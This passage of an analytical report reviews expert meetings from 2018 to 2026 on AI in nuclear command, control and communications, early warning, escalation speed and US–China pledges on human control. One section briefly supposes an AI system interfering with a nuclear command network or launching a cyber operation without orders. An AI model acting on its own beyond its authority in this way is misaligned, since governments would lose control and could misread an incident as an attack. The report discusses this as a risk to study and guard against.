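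Johnson considered how a group without nuclear weapons might spread false information to make one nuclear power exaggerate the threat from another. Leaders would have to believe the falsehood, or at least feel unable to ignore it, even though they could consult intelligence agencies and diplomats. This is more plausible when they have only minutes to decide or when a cyberattack has interrupted their normal communications. Participants stressed that deterrence depends on clear communication, but the summary includes no case in which false media had brought nuclear powers close to war.

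### Uses that could make a crisis safer

Participants also thought AI might improve stability in some ways. It could help early-warning radars process signals and help defenders find intruders and malicious software in computer networks. Better warning would make leaders less likely to mistake a fault for an attack, and better network security would help protect NC3. A country has less reason to fear a rival's progress in these areas than in targeting, because a rival with reliable warning is less likely to launch by mistake. The benefit in cyberspace is less certain, since Davis expected AI to help attackers as much as defenders.

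Like Davis, participants thought AI could also strengthen conventional deterrence. For that, an enemy has to believe the defences work, and Davis warned that a huge, unproven network of AI systems might lack credibility and invite a challenge. The doubts about readiness therefore apply to AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

### If AI works perfectly

Some of these dangers would shrink as AI became more reliable, while others would remain.

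| Danger | Does it require AI to fail? | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Striking the wrong target | Yes, through its own error or an enemy's deception | Better data, testing and human checks |
| Unforeseen interactions | Yes, though each system may work properly alone | Joint testing, which is hardest with enemy systems |
| Misleading predictions | Yes | Greater accuracy and independent evidence |
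| Too little time for diplomacy | No | Deliberate delays before escalation |
| Cyberattack on NC3 | No | Stronger cyber defence and backup communications |
| False media | No | Trusted communication between leaders |

Better AI could even increase the danger from speed, because commanders who trusted a system would have less reason to slow it down. If the sceptics at the workshop were right, the main risk was that armies would use faulty systems too soon, but the good systems that the enthusiasts expected might let armies fight too fast for diplomats to intervene.

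For a faster battle to lead to nuclear war, somebody must still decide to escalate, or must have decided beforehand to make the response automatic. The summary mentions automatic responses as a possibility but does not identify any country that had planned one. Governments could let machines defend a ship against missiles within seconds and still take hours to decide whether to widen the war. Waiting that long would be hardest for a government that was losing its forces quickly and feared it would soon have nothing left to fight with.

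## What has happened since, 2019 to 2026

Both hosts continued to hold meetings about AI, and nuclear command systems became a larger part of the discussion. On 17 and 18 January 2024, the Center for Global Security Research brought together more than 50 people from the United States and allied countries. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants distrusted the usual measures of who leads in AI, including spending, patents, published articles, new doctorates and market share. They also thought the Chinese Communist Party had an interest in inflating its successes. The unexplained $300 billion in the 2018 summary is the kind of figure they distrusted.

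The nuclear panel was less worried than the 2018 workshop, concluding that competition in AI and the use of AI in NC3 posed "little risk to stability". Panellists thought AI could safely help with early warning, sensor data and equipment maintenance, but they wanted more trust in it before leaders relied on it for decisions, because its biases might not be obvious. They also thought that AI would upset stability if it made nuclear forces much easier to destroy, and that false information from language models could sway leaders. The panel's conclusion about low risk seems to apply mainly to AI as governments were then using it, which did not include launching weapons.

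### The April 2025 exercise

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology held a day-long exercise in Washington for more than 60 people. Its account, *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), lists among the participants a former commander of US nuclear forces, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, officials in charge of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Palantir. The organisers asked how new AI in the world's NC3 systems would change strategic stability over the next five years.

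*AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), a scenario booklet from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes four imaginary worlds for an exercise built on two uncertainties: how far nuclear powers would put AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and what rules they would agree on.

| World | AI in NC3 | International rules | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Extensive | Strong | AI errors cause near misses over Ukraine and Taiwan, and most nuclear powers then sign a declaration begun by the United States and China. AI may not recommend targets. |
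| AI Arms Race | Extensive | None | AI updates target lists in real time, and people struggle to keep up. |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Support tasks only | Declarations and reporting, hard to verify | Nuclear powers hold back, but some quietly prepare to do otherwise. |
| Asymmetric Instability | Limited in the United States and China, extensive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Weak | False alarms nearly cause escalation, and the cautious powers wonder whether to follow the others. |

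In each world, groups considered three parts of NC3. Strategic warning detects an attack or signs that one is coming. Decision support combines information into a picture that leaders can use, and adaptive targeting revises the list of targets as new intelligence arrives. American NC3 has about 204 systems. Sylvia Mishra, one of the designers, explained in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025) that they chose these three areas because they expected AI to go furthest, and to create the most risk, there.

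The groups were told not to "fight the scenario". They began by listing eight to ten decisions or events that could produce it by 2030. They then discussed how AI would affect human oversight, the risk of false alarms and the safeguards against miscalculation, and ended with questions for further research.

The few findings in the Institute's account come from its chief executive, Philip Reiner, rather than from the groups' answers. He said the Institute's work had shown that military purchasing could not keep up with innovation, and that NC3 operators were reluctant to add powerful new tools because they distrusted the data. He nevertheless expected AI to "seep into" many nuclear systems over time, including those for warning, combining intelligence, routing messages and drawing up options. Governments still had no good way to show one another what they were doing.

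Neither the 2018 workshop nor the 2025 exercise was a wargame. The workshop held panels on whether AI mattered for deterrence at all. The exercise assumed that it did, covered only NC3, and had participants reason backwards from a given future. This method is better for finding possible causes and safeguards, but poor for estimating probabilities. The designers had already written AI-caused near misses into the scenarios, and had made both worlds with strong rules stable and both worlds without them unstable. The exercise therefore could not test whether AI would cause near misses or whether rules would prevent them.

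Two meetings at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, discussed similar questions. About 30 people attended the first, in February 2025. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants knew of no American guidance for judging proposals to put more AI into NC3. But much of the system was too old to run modern AI, which gave the government time to write that guidance. More than 60 people attended the second meeting, in February 2026, and divided the possible uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to advising the president. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they reached no single view on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous, because the answer depended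 on the task and on what people still did themselves.

These meetings reached different conclusions about early warning. The Center's panel in 2024 and the Federation's participants in 2025 put it among the safer uses of AI, while the Institute put it among the riskiest. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who wrote a paper for the Federation's 2026 meeting, made the best argument for the first view, which is that American missile warning is already highly automated, so AI probably adds a modest risk of false alarms. Mishra was more concerned with the consequences of a mistake, since a government that wrongly believes an attack is coming may fire first. Both can be right, because an error can be rare and still be the most dangerous one in the system.

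### Who decides to launch

The 2018 participants expected leaders to keep the decision to launch for themselves, and governments have since promised to do so. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). By the Federation of American Scientists' count, four of the five major nuclear powers had made political statements to this effect. Congress also stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the rule that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order.

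The Biden–Xi statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can still use AI to detect an attack, pick targets and recommend a response. The statement doesn't define human control or provide any way to check it, and a president with five minutes to decide and a single recommendation on a screen would still meet its standard.

Long described how a government might reach that point gradually. American presidents have a binder of reference material, the Black Book, for urgent nuclear decisions. The government could move it to a tablet, link it to databases, then have the software offer information the president seemed to want and, finally, recommend options with their pros and cons. A person would still give the order at every stage. Long thought each step could be reasonable but was probably riskier than the one before.

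Long also found a weakness in the 2018 argument that autocrats would never give up control. A dictator who expects to die in a first strike, and who trusts no general or successor, might see AI as a way to keep control after death. The Soviet Union had this problem when it built Perimetr, its system for enabling retaliation if its leaders were killed. Long imagined software that copied the leader's judgement, though nobody knows whether it would work. The United States and China have rejected leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI, but the temptation would be greatest in countries with less secure leaders and weaker forces.

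American and Chinese diplomacy on AI became more active in 2026, but not much more specific. When Xi visited the White House in September, the Chinese account of the meeting included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lonergan pointed out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification, and classed them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding, rather than as arms control.

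Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described is much broader than the 2024 statement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described a narrower understanding, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and noted that neither government had explained how it would work. The narrower version is more plausible, because Bessent's, taken literally, would require a person to approve a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile.

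Russia has done less. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reported only general language on nuclear risks. Trump also opposed global rules for AI at the same gathering. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and that year's review conference for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) still holds that nuclear uses of AI may offer more room for agreement than other AI or nuclear issues. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that such agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

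So the 2018 prediction has held up as far as anyone outside these governments can tell.

### Finding hidden nuclear forces

AI now does some of the searching that workshop participants expected it to do in 2018. Long wrote that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of its first look at satellite images, because there are too many for people to examine. Much American targeting, nuclear and conventional, is based on these images.

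The Center's 2024 panel expected AI to help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. Buchanan and colleagues describe a possible arms race in which one side uses AI to make decoys imitate the emissions of real equipment and the other uses AI to try to tell the two apart. An underwater decoy, for example, could copy the sound of a submarine. Panellists thought that AI-aided sensors and underwater drones might make submarines easier to detect, but seawater still severely limits how signals travel.

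Geist and Lohn estimated that an attacker would need three large warheads for each mobile launcher at a flight time of ten minutes. By that estimate, 100 launchers would require 300 warheads. If every launcher had three decoys that the attacker's software mistook for real launchers, there would be 400 apparent targets and the attacker would need 1,200 warheads. Better software that correctly ruled out two-thirds of the decoys would reduce this to 600, provided that it never ruled out a real launcher. The threatened country could then respond with more or better decoys, which are presumably cheaper than missiles.

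Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 meeting heard from two academic experts on China and discussed how China might see this contest. Some thought China was enlarging its arsenal because it feared for the survival of its forces, and that American image recognition could threaten its mobile missiles. China's submarines were not an easy alternative, because their louder engines made them easier to find. But China might use AI to track the systems searching for its launchers and hide from them. The Federation acknowledged having little public information about Chinese leaders' views on AI, but an official Chinese paper from 2021, which Lonergan quotes, warns that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage the global strategic balance. According to the Center's 2024 panel, defence analysts in Russia were studying how AI might help American conventional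 weapons destroy Russian nuclear forces.

These are judgements about fear and possibility, and none of them measures how often AI finds real launchers or submarines. Weapons programmes are easier to observe. Perry World House cites China's nuclear build-up, a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, and the large expansion of American missile defence that Trump announced in January 2025. Participants in the 2018 workshop worried about this kind of missile defence being combined with better ways to find launchers and submarines. But governments had other reasons for these decisions. Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's arsenal were important obstacles to replacing New START, and neither depended on AI. The case that AI could drive an arms race is stronger than it was in 2018, but there is still only weak support for the claim that it is already the main driver.

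### Speed and escalation

Davis's warning that fast machines would leave no time for diplomacy came up again at the Federation's 2026 meeting. One panellist argued that delay is useful in itself, because talking to an enemy through human channels slows both sides down. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, is "AI-first" and treats adoption as a race. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how software that recommends actions to commanders can speed up targeting and shorten the time for decisions.

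Defenders of faster analysis say it gives leaders more time to think. If a warning came 15 minutes before impact and analysis took 10 minutes, AI that halved the analysis time would give leaders 10 minutes instead of 5. But some participants at the Federation's 2025 meeting feared that AI would encourage leaders to decide sooner, which would speed up the conflict. The extra five minutes help only if leaders use them to think and the enemy does not use similar software to attack faster.

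There is little experimental evidence on which effect is stronger. In a workshop for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, participants considered an imaginary attack in the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones and ranked possible responses by how likely each seemed to escalate the conflict. The resulting report also considered specially designed nuclear weapons whose electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics, might stop military AI. It concluded that the use of AI did not make a nuclear response more likely, and that the choice of target, the amount of damage and the number of deaths mattered instead.

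This helps correct the idea that an AI-enabled attack is especially provocative. It is weak evidence against Davis, because participants ranked options rather than choosing one before a deadline, and the scenario covered only one imaginary attack. The report itself concluded that AI can worsen existing risks of accidents and unintended escalation. To test Davis's argument, researchers would need to give similar groups the same crisis with different amounts of time to respond, and see whether those with less time escalated more.

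Any effect of AI is also hard to isolate in real crises, because nuclear powers can escalate fast for ordinary political and military reasons. In May 2025, for example, a conflict between India and Pakistan lasted only days but quickly grew to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

American and Chinese security experts have since described a danger that the 2018 summary largely missed. An AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation, and the affected government could have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In 2018 participants mostly discussed AI as something governments would use against each other. If a system caused such an incident without orders, its own government might not know what had happened, and an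 honest denial would be hard to believe. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to could help, but only if officials answer within minutes and the other side trusts them.

### Ready for war?

Lonergan cites recent demonstrations of AI on the battlefield in Ukraine and the Middle East, and lists its military uses as analysing intelligence, recommending targets, helping with command, and letting machines manoeuvre and find targets on their own. The 2018 sceptics' view that AI was "not ready" no longer holds as a forecast of whether armies would use it in combat. Their doubts about its reliability have not been refuted, however, since armies at war often use equipment that works only some of the time. The Center's 2024 participants thought Russia had had limited success in Ukraine with uncrewed vehicles and with AI for command.

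The Federation's 2026 participants called current models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. Ordinary software tests may therefore miss the failures that matter in war, and participants wanted the government to test people and AI working together. Long was more optimistic about targeting and suggested that machine learning might reduce the risk of mistakes like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But AI would have helped in Belgrade only if it had checked the faulty location data against better sources, and it could just as easily have repeated the error faster.

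The workshop was right that the government would depend on private companies with views of their own. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and a federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). An Institute for Security and Technology survey of 111 national security experts found that the government lacked the ability to verify AI companies' claims, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

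Prediction, which Davis had thought too unreliable for decisions about war, has changed the most, and AI is no longer much worse than people at forecasting world events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but 20 points a year earlier.

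SCSP and CETaS's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a joint American and British study, examined how AI might help governments avoid surprise by an adversary. But an AI that matches professional forecasters is still not reliable enough to judge a nuclear crisis, because the professionals aren't either. There are also few past nuclear crises to learn from, and the enemy may be hiding its plans or planting false evidence.

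A forecaster can also get a good average score while failing on the one day that matters. Suppose an enemy launches a surprise attack on one day in 1,000, and a forecaster puts the chance at 0.1 per cent every day. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, averages the squared errors, so 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. This forecaster would get about 0.001, which is nearly perfect, despite never giving a warning.
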